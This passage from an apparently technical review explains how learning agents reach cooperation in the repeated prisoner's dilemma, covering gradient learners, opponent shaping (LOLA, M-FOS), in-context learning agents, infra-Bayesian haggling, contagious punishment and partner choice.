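and take the average over the population. If the average is positive, every player gains by raising p. As they do so, the average rises further, so the process continues until everyone plays tit-for-tat. With c/b = 1/2, one tit-for-tat player counts for about as much as two defectors, so in a population of only those two types slightly more than a third must play tit-for-tat.

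This half of the theorem applies only if q is held at its minimum. In the full model, players begin to forgive before all of them reach tit-for-tat. The other half gives a condition under which everyone ends at always defect, and it holds without that restriction. One population that meets this condition has 35 per cent of players at always defect and the rest spread evenly over values of p up to about 0.72.

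Neither simulated population met either condition when its forgiveness ran out. The equal-rate population met the condition for defection by step 1,900, so its final collapse is proved from that step onward. The mixed-rate population began to forgive before it met the condition for tit-for-tat, so the only evidence for its recovery is the simulation.

A second theorem shows that when everyone has the maximum p, only generous tit-for-tat at the exact limit leaves no one with a reason to change q. Each player's reciprocity then equals c/b, so nobody's payoff depends on its own strategy. That also makes the outcome fragile, because no player has an incentive to keep its current strategy, and a slight change by even one of them can lead the others to change theirs.

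Whether a population recovers from such a disturbance depends on its players' learning rates. In 500 simulations, Wolfe and Plotkin shifted the strategies of some or all of 250 players slightly away from generous tit-for-tat. Populations with mixed rates always returned to full reciprocity, and populations with equal rates never did. Their proof that recovery is impossible with equal rates covers only the case in which everyone moves to the same strategy with reciprocity below c/b and the learning rate is not too high.

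A population with equal learning rates also approached generous tit-for-tat when Wolfe and Plotkin added random noise to every step. Cooperation became more common as the benefit rose relative to the cost, and at some low ratios, no spread of learning rates they tried was enough to produce it. Results varied widely from run to run in populations of 10, but with 1,000 learners, nearly every run with the same settings ended the same way.

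### Meeting one partner at a time

An earlier model produced cooperation among gradient learners that all had the same learning rate. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) simulated 1,000 learners with memory-one strategies and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. At each step, the learners played a repeated game in pairs, averaging 10,000 rounds, and then each made one small gradient update. In one version the pairs were permanent, and in the other the learners were randomly paired again before each step.

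With permanent pairs, the average payoff ended slightly above 1, the payoff for mutual defection. With random partners, it first fell and then rose to 3, the payoff for full cooperation, in all 100 runs. Each meeting lasted long enough for ordinary retaliation to work, so the result did not depend on players punishing defection against others.

The two models differ in when learners update. In McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin's model, a learner adjusts its strategy to one partner, carries the new strategy to the next, and adjusts again. In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, a learner plays the whole population before adjusting.

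McAvoy and colleagues also tracked reactive strategies in an infinitely large population to see how cooperation recovered. After 400 steps, most players had moved toward always defect, but some remained close to tit-for-tat. By step 3,000, defectors who met these reciprocators were learning to cooperate more, and by step 10,000 most players reciprocated cooperation and forgave some defections. A few reciprocators can influence the whole population when partners are random, whereas a learner permanently paired with someone who does not reciprocate never meets anyone else who could reward it for cooperating.

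Given this calculation, it is also unclear how far Wolfe and Plotkin's result for equal learning rates extends. In an infinitely large population, the random meetings average out, so the strategies follow the average gradient, much as they do when everyone plays everyone. Yet McAvoy and colleagues' population reached cooperation with a single learning rate.

Different starting strategies may be part of the reason. McAvoy and colleagues mainly used a distribution that favors probabilities near 0 and 1. For reactive strategies, it would place about 4 per cent of players within 0.1 of tit-for-tat on both p and q, compared with 1 per cent under Wolfe and Plotkin's even spread. But when McAvoy and colleagues simulated 1,000 memory-one players starting from an even spread, the players still came close to full cooperation, taking about ten times as long. The two models also differ in payoffs and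 step size, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most.

Random partners also helped in a harder version of the dilemma. With payoffs of 9, 3, 0 and −1, players do best by taking turns defecting, which gives them an average of 4. Most permanent pairs ended in defection, but large populations learned to take turns. Small groups did not reliably find the best outcome. If everyone starts by always defecting, adding partners cannot help, because nobody rewards cooperation. In the battle of the sexes, where players do best by making different choices, permanent pairs did better than random ones.

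### What the models leave out

Reactive strategies ignore a player's own last move, so they do not include grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift. The sign rule does not hold for memory-one strategies, because the gradient can raise some probabilities and lower others. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, calculated the gradient at 6,561 strategies for players facing copies of themselves, with c/b = 0.1. The gradient raised all four probabilities at 22 per cent of these strategies, lowered all four at 50 per cent, and had mixed signs at nearly all the rest. Reactive players facing copies of themselves would raise both probabilities in about 40 per cent of cases at the same c/b.

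The learners in both population models calculate exact gradients, so they must know their opponents' strategies or have an equally good way to predict the effect of a small change to their own. Real learners have to estimate this effect from a limited number of rounds. *Selfish optimization* suggests that exact gradients are not essential, since learners with random partners also did well by testing random changes to their strategies. Those learners still compared exact payoffs, however, and unreliable payoff information may do more harm than the lack of exact gradients. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023), simulated populations cooperated more when players compared strategies by exact expected payoffs than when they remembered only a few recent payoffs. Those players changed strategy by an evolutionary process, so the result may not carry over to gradient learners.

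Wolfe and Plotkin also assume that players do not discount the future. Discounting raises the threshold for reciprocity to c/(bδ), for the same reason that it lowers the limit on forgiveness. In the running game, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 0.37 at δ = 0.9 and 0.67 at δ = 0.5. If p and q start at random, the chance that a player exceeds the threshold falls from 22 per cent without discounting to 20 per cent at δ = 0.9 and 6 per cent at δ = 0.5. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with discounting in which pairs of ordinary gradient learners reached cooperation in 8 per cent of runs, compared with 32 to 37 per cent for learners that anticipated each other's updates.

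## Learners that model the other player

An ordinary gradient learner treats the other player's strategy as fixed, so it does not account for one of the main reasons to reciprocate. If it rewards cooperation and punishes defection, a partner that is also learning will learn to cooperate more. Learners that account for this often cooperate with each other, but they can also exploit partners that learn while treating the other player's strategy as fixed.

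### The extra term in LOLA

Opponent shaping means choosing one's behavior partly for its effect on what the other player learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method of this kind called LOLA. Let θ₁ be the learner's strategy, here a list of its probabilities of cooperating, and θ₂ the other player's strategy. V₁ and V₂ are their expected payoffs. An ordinary gradient learner with learning rate α changes its strategy by

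α × ∂V₁/∂θ₁.

A LOLA learner changes its strategy by

α × [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂].

The extra term comes from assuming that the other player is about to take an ordinary gradient step with learning rate η. The factor ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the learner gains when the other player's strategy changes. The other player moves in the direction ∂V₂/∂θ₂, and the last factor measures how much the learner can alter that direction by changing its own strategy. The product, summed over all the other player's probabilities, is what the learner gains by changing the other player's incentives.

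Suppose that in the running game the other player cooperates in half of all rounds, whatever the learner does, and can learn only by changing that rate. The learner cooperates with probability p after the other player cooperates and q after it defects, and both start at 0.5. The other player gains 3(p − q) − 1 points per unit increase in its cooperation rate. This gain rises by 3 per unit increase in p and falls by 3 per unit increase in q. The learner gains 3 points per unit increase in the other player's rate. With η = 0.1, the extra term is therefore 0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.9 for p and −0.9 for q.

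| | Ordinary gradient | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (after cooperation) | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| q (after defection) | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 |

An ordinary learner would lower both p and q and drift toward always defecting. The LOLA learner raises p and lowers q, which moves it toward tit-for-tat. If η were below about 0.06, the extra term would be too small to keep p from falling too.

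### What LOLA learners achieved

Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 for T, R, P and S. Adding 2 to each gives a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, so cooperation is harder to sustain than in the running game. The other main studies discussed later in this section use the same game with a different constant added to each payoff.

With δ = 0.96 and exact gradients, two ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round over 50 training runs and cooperated about 2 per cent of the time. Two LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and cooperated about 94 per cent of the time, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When the learners had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, the LOLA average fell to −1.17 and varied more between runs. In simulations by Shcherbinin and colleagues, such learners cooperated less reliably in some settings.

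A player also had an incentive to adopt LOLA. Switching from ordinary learning to LOLA raised its payoff from −1.99 to −1.28 against an ordinary learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA learner. Foerster and colleagues also tried a more elaborate learner that assumed its opponent was using LOLA. It got −1.17 against a LOLA learner, less than LOLA's −1.04, which suggested that LOLA might be hard to exploit. They did not claim to have proved this, and warned that methods that search more widely might exploit it.

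The exact version of LOLA needs to know the other player's strategy, which a real opponent might hide. "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" tested how much this matters with the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of color. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA learners picked up were their own color, but this fell to about 60 per cent when they had to estimate each other's strategies from past moves.

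### When both players try to shape

LOLA assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) describes their behavior as "arrogant", because each assumes that it can steer the other without having to adapt to the other's steering. They can also move away from outcomes where ordinary learners would stay.

The assumption did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma but a lot in chicken, where two players drive toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. In the version used in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), a player who goes straight while the other swerves earns 1 point, and both players lose 100 if they crash. After one update, a LOLA learner usually goes straight to make the other player swerve. This works against most learners, but two LOLA learners crashed so often that they averaged about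 −86 points.

*LOQA* (2024) lists several attempts to repair LOLA. One blends it with a more stable method that has strong convergence guarantees. Another, COLA, tries to make the learners' assumptions about each other consistent. Assuming that the opponent also uses LOLA doesn't solve the problem, because the opponent would then need to make the same assumption about the learner, and so on without end.

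### Extorting a learner

Lu and colleagues avoided this regress with M-FOS, a method that learns by trial and error to shape its opponents. It trains on long sequences of repeated games. M-FOS chooses a strategy before each game, and the opponent updates its own strategy afterward. M-FOS is rewarded for its total payoff over 100 of these updates, so it can learn to give up points early to gain more later. It needs no information about how the opponent learns or what payoffs the opponent receives, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma its input includes the opponent's current strategy.

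The next table shows average payoffs and the rates of cooperation that they imply. Mutual cooperation is worth −1 and mutual defection −2.

| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff | First cooperates | Second cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Ordinary learner | −1.30 | −1.52 | 55% | 63% |
| M-FOS | Ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 | 40% | 95% |
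| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 | 36% | 82% |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 | 99% | 99% |

The ordinary learner did worse against M-FOS than if it had always defected, which would have earned it at least −2. A fixed extortion strategy could not have caused this. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the ordinary learner cooperated, then alternated between extortion and outright defection. Because the ordinary learner adjusted in small steps, it was always responding to a strategy that M-FOS had already abandoned. Against an opponent that saw M-FOS's next strategy and played the best reply to it, M-FOS played something close to ordinary extortion and averaged −0.71.

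The result against LOLA is less certain. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better score for each match. Only the version trained by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and mutates the best performers, exploited LOLA. The other version scored −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, so both cooperated almost all the time.

Two M-FOS players cooperated by playing strategies close to tit-for-tat, but they needed a training schedule, because the outcome of training two learners together otherwise depends heavily on where they start. They first trained only against ordinary learners and learned to exploit them. Lu and colleagues then gradually replaced the ordinary learners with other M-FOS players, and the players learned to cooperate with each other.

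### Adapting within a single game

In 2025 Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed an explanation for this pattern. A learner that can shape others does best against an ordinary learner by extorting it. When two such learners meet, each pushes the other toward cooperating, so a population that contains both kinds of learner can end up cooperating.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, including Meulemans, asked whether one kind of agent could fill both roles. Their agents use sequence models, networks that take in everything that has happened so far in a game. Like language models, these agents can adapt during a game without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning. Training changes their parameters between games.

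The payoffs were T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, and each game lasted 100 rounds. An agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one strategy whose five probabilities of cooperating were drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced and had to infer this from the opponent's moves.

Weis and colleagues trained some agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes moves more likely if they lead to better results than expected. They trained others with a new method, predictive policy improvement (PPI), in which a model learns to predict both players' moves and the payoffs. Before each move, a PPI agent uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds, then slightly raises the probability of the move that does better. If cooperating comes out 10 points ahead, the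 odds of cooperating rise by about 10 per cent. These small changes accumulate because the model is retrained after every 20,000 games on all the games so far. Training began with 200,000 games between random fixed strategies, followed by 30 of these 20,000-game phases.

Agents trained in either way came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then removed one part of the design at a time, with ten runs for each version:

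| Training | Outcome between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Learning agents and random fixed strategies, identities hidden | Cooperation |
| The same opponents, but the agent is told whom it faces | Defection |
| Other learning agents only | Defection |

In the second version, the agent received a fixed opponent's exact probabilities at the start of the game, or a row of zeros if the opponent was a learning agent. It therefore knew whom it was facing and had no need to adapt during the game. In the third version, it didn't meet a wide enough variety of opponents to make adapting worthwhile. An opponent can only shape an agent that adapts, so in both versions the pairs defected, as ordinary learners usually do.

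### How extortion turns into cooperation

To test this explanation, Weis and colleagues trained agents in separate stages. They first trained a PPI agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy within a single game and play the best reply. They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it.

The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, taking most of the gain while cooperating remained the frozen agent's best reply. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 per round, more than its victim but less than the 1 point each would have earned if both had always cooperated. An A2C agent trained the same way earned about 1.25 against a frozen A2C agent. An extortioner can earn at most 1.5 if its victim never accepts less than the 0 points it could get by always defecting.

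The researchers then trained two extortioners against each other. Within each game, each agent pressured the other into cooperating more, and training then reinforced the change. The PPI agents came to cooperate. The A2C agents also moved toward cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later went back to defecting.

Two extortioners can end up cooperating if they learn, although two players with the same fixed extortion strategy never cooperate. In the running game, suppose both start by cooperating with probability 0.6 after the other cooperates and never after the other defects. Each faces an opponent with a reciprocity of 0.6, well above the threshold of 1/3, so each gains by cooperating more. If both follow the gradient rule in small steps, they first start to forgive defections and then return cooperation more often. They end up cooperating in every round, with strategies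 that always return cooperation and forgive two defections in five.

An extortioner must reciprocate, because it has to reward cooperation to get any. Training against opponents that adapt therefore teaches agents to reciprocate, which random starting strategies usually don't do. The calculation applies to simple gradient learners, not sequence models, but the direction of change is the same in both.

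Weis and colleagues also examined agents partway through training with the full mix of opponents. Early in a game, these agents tried to extort other learning agents, and cooperation then increased. When they recognized a fixed opponent that did not reciprocate, they mostly defected. Training with fixed opponents thus kept the agents adaptive, which left them open to extortion by each other.

The experiments cover only one game and small networks, and the agents that cooperated had trained against the same mix of opponents. Every game had exactly 100 rounds, which according to the paper is long enough for networks of this size to play as if the game had no end. More capable agents might learn to defect in the last round, and defection could then spread backward to earlier rounds.

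The paper's theorems show that under certain continuity assumptions training has at least one resting point, but that point may be mutual defection, so the theorems do not settle whether PPI agents will cooperate. Even an agent that predicts the course of play perfectly can be wrong about what would follow moves it never makes. Two agents could therefore keep defecting because each wrongly predicts that the other would not reciprocate cooperation.

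### Learning about an equally complex learner

LOLA's difficulty with other LOLA learners is part of a more general problem. A Bayesian learner starts by assigning a probability to each of a set of hypotheses about the other player, then shifts probability toward those that predict well. It can learn to predict the other player only if it gave the true hypothesis some probability at the start, a requirement theorists call a grain of truth.

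Suppose Alice can consider every hypothesis simpler than she is. If Bob is as complex as Alice and is modelling her, he may not match any of them. Alice could become more complex to include him, but Bob would then have to become more complex to model her. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed a solution based on a reflective oracle, an idealized device that can answer questions about agents that use the same device. However, all the agents must use the same oracle, and there are a huge number of possible oracles.

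The post *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which develops an idea of the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, proposes an "infra-Bayesian" learner. This means that the learner's hypotheses can leave some of the other player's behavior unspecified, and that it plans for the worst case in whatever they leave unspecified.

The hypothesis "the other player always cooperates after I cooperate" is true of tit-for-tat and of every version of generous tit-for-tat, however often the player forgives, because it doesn't cover what happens after a defection. The learner doesn't have to estimate the rate of forgiveness to see that always cooperating guarantees it the payoff for mutual cooperation.

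### Haggling

The learner keeps a finite set of such hypotheses, each with a prior probability. It then repeats four steps:

1. Discard every hypothesis that the other player's moves have contradicted.
2. Among the rest, find those under which it could guarantee itself the highest payoff.
3. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to their prior probabilities.
4. Play the best strategy under that hypothesis until the other player contradicts it.

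The learner's demand is the payoff it could guarantee itself under its current hypothesis. It tries the most favorable hypotheses first, so its demand starts high and falls as the other player's moves contradict those hypotheses. Optimistic Q-learners similarly give up on defection when it earns less than they had estimated. The learner never runs out of hypotheses, because the set always includes one under which the other player might do anything, and no move can contradict it.

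The post's prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each player starts with a demand close to 3, on the hypothesis that the other will let itself be exploited. Both therefore defect, which contradicts their hypotheses, so they try others and gradually lower their demands. They can settle only once their demands are compatible. Both players can get 2 by cooperating in every round, but no pattern of play gives them both 2.5.

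The outcome depends on how quickly each player lowers its demands:

| Players' hypotheses | Likely outcome according to the post |
|---|---|
| Similar sets | Both cooperate nearly all the time, for about 2 each |
| The first has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses | Both cooperate in some rounds, and the second exploits the first in the others |
| The first has far fewer ambitious hypotheses | The first gets 1, and the second gets 1 or possibly 2.5 |

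The first player gets 1 and the second gets 2.5 if they cooperate in half of the rounds and the second exploits the first in the other half. According to the post, 1 each is more likely, because the hypothesis that the other player might do anything is simple and impossible to refute, and a learner that falls back on it always defects. As with extortion, a player does better by holding out for longer, but both may lose if the gap between them is too wide.

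### Passwords

Besides making compatible demands, both players have to start cooperating at the same time. To achieve this, the post relies on what it calls password hypotheses. Under such a hypothesis, if the learner plays a particular sequence of moves, such as cooperate, defect, defect, the other player will then cooperate for as long as the learner does. The hypothesis doesn't specify the other player's moves while the learner is entering the password.

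Suppose both players are trying passwords. If one finishes first and starts cooperating, the other may still have a defection left in its own password, which would contradict the first player's hypothesis. The first player then tries another password. If both finish in the same round, both start cooperating and each finds its hypothesis confirmed, so neither has a reason to stop, even though neither password had any special meaning to the other player.

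The players can fail many times because there are 2 to the power n passwords of length n, while the number of ways their attempts can be out of step grows much more slowly. If passwords make up a large enough share of the hypotheses and vary enough in length, the players should finish a password at the same time before they run out of passwords to try. More complicated passwords lead to a repeating pattern of moves instead of constant cooperation, and then the players must also be at the same point in the pattern.

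### What is proved and what is conjectured

The post proves that if one of a learner's hypotheses about the other player is true, then as δ approaches 1, the learner's average payoff will be at least what that hypothesis would let it guarantee. The learner may spend a long time on a false hypothesis, but only if the other player keeps acting as if it were true. Whenever play returns to an earlier state of that hypothesis, the payoffs in between must be about as good as the learner's demand, which is at least as high as it would be under the true hypothesis. The learner's payoffs can therefore fall short only in a limited number of rounds, and these matter less as δ approaches 1.

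The learner may need a very long game to get close to the limit. The proof bounds the loss in average payoff by 3HN²R(1 − δ), where H is the number of hypotheses, N is the largest number of states in any of them, and R is the largest difference between payoffs. With 100 hypotheses of up to ten states and R = 3, the bound falls to 0.1 only when the game is expected to last about 900,000 rounds. The learner may do much better than this worst case.

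The guarantee also requires that the learner can always return to the starting point of each hypothesis. This rules out grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, even one made to test a hypothesis. If a reciprocator defects once by accident, the learner permanently discards the hypothesis that the other player always cooperates after cooperation. A version for players who move at random would need a statistical test for rejecting hypotheses, which the post leaves to future work.

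Cooperation between two such learners is only a conjecture. The post's conjecture is that in any two-player game they will settle either near a Pareto-efficient outcome or in a pattern where one of them gets only its security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the security level is the payoff for mutual defection. One difficulty is that the players may accidentally refute many of the passwords they need before their demands become compatible. Kosoy's own review of the post says that there is "not even a rigorous conjecture at present" about when the learners would reach such outcomes.

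With three or more players, even the informal argument for efficiency no longer holds. In one of the post's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3 points. They get what they ask for if the requests are 3, 3 and 1, or 1, 1 and 3. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing. Any other combination gives everyone nothing. If all three start by asking for 3 and lower their demands at a similar rate, Alice and Bob will settle at 2, which leaves all three players worse off than 3, 3 and 1 would.

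### What each method needs to know

| Method | Information about the other player | Preparation | Support for cooperation between two such learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Its payoffs, how it learns, and its strategy or an estimate of it | None | Simulations |
| M-FOS | Its current strategy | Training against ordinary learners, then other M-FOS players | Simulations |
| Sequence models | Its moves in the current game | Hundreds of thousands of games against varied opponents | Simulations |
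| Infra-Bayesian haggling | Its moves, and hypotheses that include a true one | None | Informal argument |

LOLA makes the strongest assumptions about the other player and can fail badly when they are false. M-FOS and the sequence models learn from experience instead, so their performance against a new opponent depends on which players they trained with. Hagglers need neither a model of how the other player learns nor prior training, but they may need a very long game. Players that can read each other's programs could avoid much of this guesswork.

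M-FOS could exploit ordinary learners because they responded predictably to its strategy. The sequence-model agents could be exploited for a similar reason, but when two of them played each other, this vulnerability let each push the other toward cooperation. Adapting to another player is therefore safest when that player also adapts.

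## Random partners, chosen partners and reputation

Reciprocity between two players works only if they meet again. In what economists call anonymous random matching, players get a new random partner every round and cannot recognize anyone. A victim cannot retaliate against the defector, and the defector's next partner knows nothing about what happened.

### Contagious punishment

Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that a community can sustain cooperation even when each player knows only its own experience. Players use a version of grim trigger in which each player cooperates until it meets a defector or defects itself, then defects against every partner. Defection spreads through the population and eventually hurts the player who started it.

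The table follows four players in the running game after Ann defects in round 1.

| Round | Pairs | Who defects | Who has defected or met a defector by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann–Ben, Cara–Dan | Ann | Ann, Ben |
| 2 | Ann–Ben, Cara–Dan | Ann, Ben | Ann, Ben |
| 3 | Ann–Cara, Ben–Dan | Ann, Ben | All four |
| 4 onward | Any | All four | All four |

In round 2, Ann meets Ben again with probability 1/3, and defection doesn't spread to anyone else that round. Otherwise Ann and Ben each meet a cooperator, and all four players defect from round 3 on.

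For cooperation to be an equilibrium, Ann must not gain by starting this. Let V be her expected total from round 2 on, while she and Ben are the only defectors. If she meets Ben, she gets 1 and nothing changes. If she meets Cara or Dan, she gets 4 and then 1 in every later round. So

V = (1/3)(1 + δV) + (2/3)(4 + δ/(1 − δ)).

Ann does best to keep cooperating if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δV, or δ ≥ 0.54. This threshold is higher than the 1/3 that grim trigger needs with a fixed partner, because Ann can exploit other cooperators before the punishment reaches everyone. In a population of 30 the punishment takes longer to spread, and the threshold rises to about 0.78 if the spread follows its average course. *A tractable analysis of contagious equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2013) derives exact formulas for the payoffs after such a punishment begins.

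Ben must also be willing to spread the punishment. He could instead absorb his loss and keep cooperating, to preserve some of the cooperation he benefits from. He would lose 1 point in round 2, whoever he met. If he met Cara or Dan, that player would keep cooperating for one more round. Ben would then have a one in three chance of meeting the same player in round 3 and getting 4 instead of 1, an average gain of 1 point. Since he meets Cara or Dan in round 2 with probability 2/3, his expected discounted gain is only 2δ/3, which is less than the 1 point he loses. Ben therefore prefers to defect at every discount factor.

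This can fail in a very large population. At first the number of defectors roughly doubles every round. If Ben holds back for one round, there will be three defectors instead of four, which delays the spread by log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 rounds. During the delay, he can exploit cooperators for 3 points a round more than he would get from defectors. To a very patient player the delay is worth about 1.2 points, more than the 1 point he loses by holding back. If victims would rather hold back, the threat meant to deter Ann is no longer credible.

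### Tuning the punishment with a lottery

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) solved this problem with a random draw that all players see. After each round, the draw determines whether the punishment continues or everyone goes back to cooperating. If it continues with probability q, players weight the next round of punishment by δq instead of δ. They can choose q so that defecting first is only slightly worse than cooperating. A victim then wants to punish, because defecting gains the victim as much as it would have gained the first defector but does the victim less additional harm, since the punishment is already spreading.

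In the four-player game with δ = 0.9, q can be as low as 0.54/0.9, or about 0.6. The lottery can therefore cancel the punishment with a probability of about 0.4 after each round and still deter defection. A single mistaken defection leads to about one and a half rounds of punishment on average, whereas without the lottery it would end cooperation permanently. Ellison showed that the equilibrium still holds with small amounts of noise and remains nearly efficient.

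He also showed that players can do without the lottery. They can, for example, split the rounds into five interleaved games, so that a defection in round 1 affects play only in rounds 6, 11, 16 and so on. At δ = 0.9, the next affected round has a weight of 0.9⁵ = 0.59, which is still above the threshold of 0.54.

In the prisoner's dilemma, punishing a partner earns the punisher an extra point. In other games, punishing may lower the punisher's payoff, which makes contagion harder to sustain. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) extended community enforcement to many such games by adding an opening phase in which one group builds trust by passing up chances to cheat. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games With Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) then proved a full folk theorem. The theorem holds without records, communication or a shared lottery, even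 if some pairs meet more often than others. Its main condition on the game is that the possible payoffs leave enough room to reward and punish players separately.

These results assume that every player responds to incentives. If one of four players always defects, everyone else will have met a defector after two and a half rounds on average, and contagious punishment will have destroyed cooperation. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proved that no strategy can sustain cooperation in the anonymous prisoner's dilemma when an unknown number of players always make the same move and no number of such players is much more likely than the numbers next to it. An ordinary player who always defects looks just like one more of these players, so the others cannot punish that behavior specifically.

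### Strangers in the laboratory

People have more trouble cooperating with strangers than the folk theorem suggests. When economists compared people who kept one partner throughout a repeated game with people who got random partners, the fixed pairs developed a norm of cooperation as they gained experience. Randomly matched players did not, even though contagious punishment could have supported one, and changing how much they knew about their partners made no difference to this. The experienced players who mostly cooperated in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data had the same partner for a whole game.

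Contagious punishment also requires confidence in many more people, because a single person who always defects is enough to set it off. If each person is a reciprocator with probability 0.8, a player with a fixed partner has an 80 per cent chance of facing one. The chance that all the other players are reciprocators is only 51 per cent in a group of four and 13 per cent in a group of ten.

### When random partners help learners

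For learners, it matters whether partners change after every round or only after a whole repeated game. In *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, Merrill and McAvoy (2025) changed partners only between games, simulating 50 gradient learners with memory-one strategies and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Learners with permanent partners soon defected. Learners with random partners also moved toward defection at first, but then came to cooperate.

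McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin had found the same reversal among learners that knew their exact gradients. It also occurred in Merrill and McAvoy's simulations, though more slowly, when learners estimated their gradients from 250 rounds of play. The reversal therefore doesn't require exact knowledge of the partner's strategy. Very small groups usually ended in defection, but groups of ten were large enough to begin cooperating consistently.

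The starting strategies mattered more. When neural networks chose the moves, populations that started with many extreme strategies cooperated reliably, while those that started with an even spread often failed to cooperate. But when each learner stored its probabilities in a table, the most extreme starting distribution gave the worst results. Merrill and McAvoy suggest that agents with extreme strategies learn too little from their payoffs about how to improve.

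Merrill and McAvoy attribute the recovery to forgiving strategies, which give a partner that has been defecting a reason to cooperate again. In one run they tracked, extortionate strategies dominated by step 20,000, but most agents had moved toward forgiveness by step 100,000. The explanation fits that run, but they did not test it by adding or removing forgiving agents.

Their paper presents the result as a challenge to earlier work in which random matching led learners to defect. Timing explains much of the conflict, because partners in the earlier work played only one round at a time and could not retaliate. The learning method matters too, since Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners mostly defected even when they changed partners only between whole games.

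Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, studied agents that played each round against a random neighbor in a network. They used 32 deep Q-learners that could see an opponent's last move, and set the benefit of cooperation at five times its cost. In networks with links placed at random, most runs ended in complete mutual defection when agents had more than about six neighbors on average. Mutual defection was less common in networks where agents were many links apart. An agent with fewer neighbors is more likely to meet the same opponent again, which probably explains part of the difference.

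Random assignment helps cooperation among gradient learners when partners change between long games and the learners start with varied enough strategies. It harms cooperation when partners change after every round, because victims lose the chance to retaliate. Cooperation then requires the whole community to punish defection, or players must be able to learn what a new partner has done before.

### Learning when to leave

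Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, let agents decide how long to stay with a partner. Twenty Q-learners played in episodes of 20 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round either player could leave, and if either did, both got random new partners from the available agents. New partners knew nothing about each other. Each agent learned one policy for first meetings and another for later rounds with the same partner.

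Mutual cooperation reached about 75 per cent after five million episodes. When agents could not choose to stay, they quickly learned to defect. The agents that could choose learned to cooperate in stages:

- Within 100 episodes, they learned to defect against new partners. Leaving then became costly, because the next partner would probably defect too, and many agents learned to stay after a first meeting.
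- By 100,000 episodes, most agents had learned to leave partners who defected in later rounds and stay with those who cooperated.
- Over the next 900,000 episodes, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation replaced defection in those later rounds.

Game theorists call defection at the start of a relationship "hazing". It deters players from exploiting one partner after another, but the deterrent is weak here. An agent that defects on a cooperative partner gains 2 points, getting 5 instead of 3. If the partner leaves, the agent loses 2 points in the first meeting with its next partner, getting 1 instead of 3. Russell and colleagues note that a related two-player model, in which any departure from the agreed sequence restarts the relationship, has no cooperative equilibrium with sequences this short.

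Their agents could still cooperate because leaving a partner had a further disadvantage. By the end, the cooperators had mostly paired up with each other, so most of the agents looking for partners were defectors. With the payoffs in the running example, hazing alone would be enough to keep patient players cooperating, because a player who defects gains only 1 point and then loses 2 at the next first meeting.

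Hazing also uses up rounds in which agents could have cooperated. About a quarter of the agents were still changing partners after each round, which probably accounts for much of the remaining defection. When the researchers let agents learn separate policies for the first, second and later rounds of a relationship, most defected in both of the first two. Mutual cooperation then reached only about 60 per cent, even after ten million episodes. Russell and colleagues think having more strategies to choose from and changing partners often made it harder for agents to learn which relationships were worth keeping.

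### Choosing whom to play

An agent that can choose its partners has less need to punish defectors, because it can avoid them. Leung and colleagues had each of 30 Q-learners pick a partner in every round of the running game, and the chosen agent could not refuse. Agents based their choice on the last move they had recorded for each of the others.

When agents recorded only what others had done to them, mutual cooperation stayed below 20 per cent. It rose above 40 per cent when both members of a pair, not just the one who had chosen, used the game to update their choice of partners. The researchers then had one randomly chosen bystander record both moves in each game, and mutual cooperation rose above 90 per cent.

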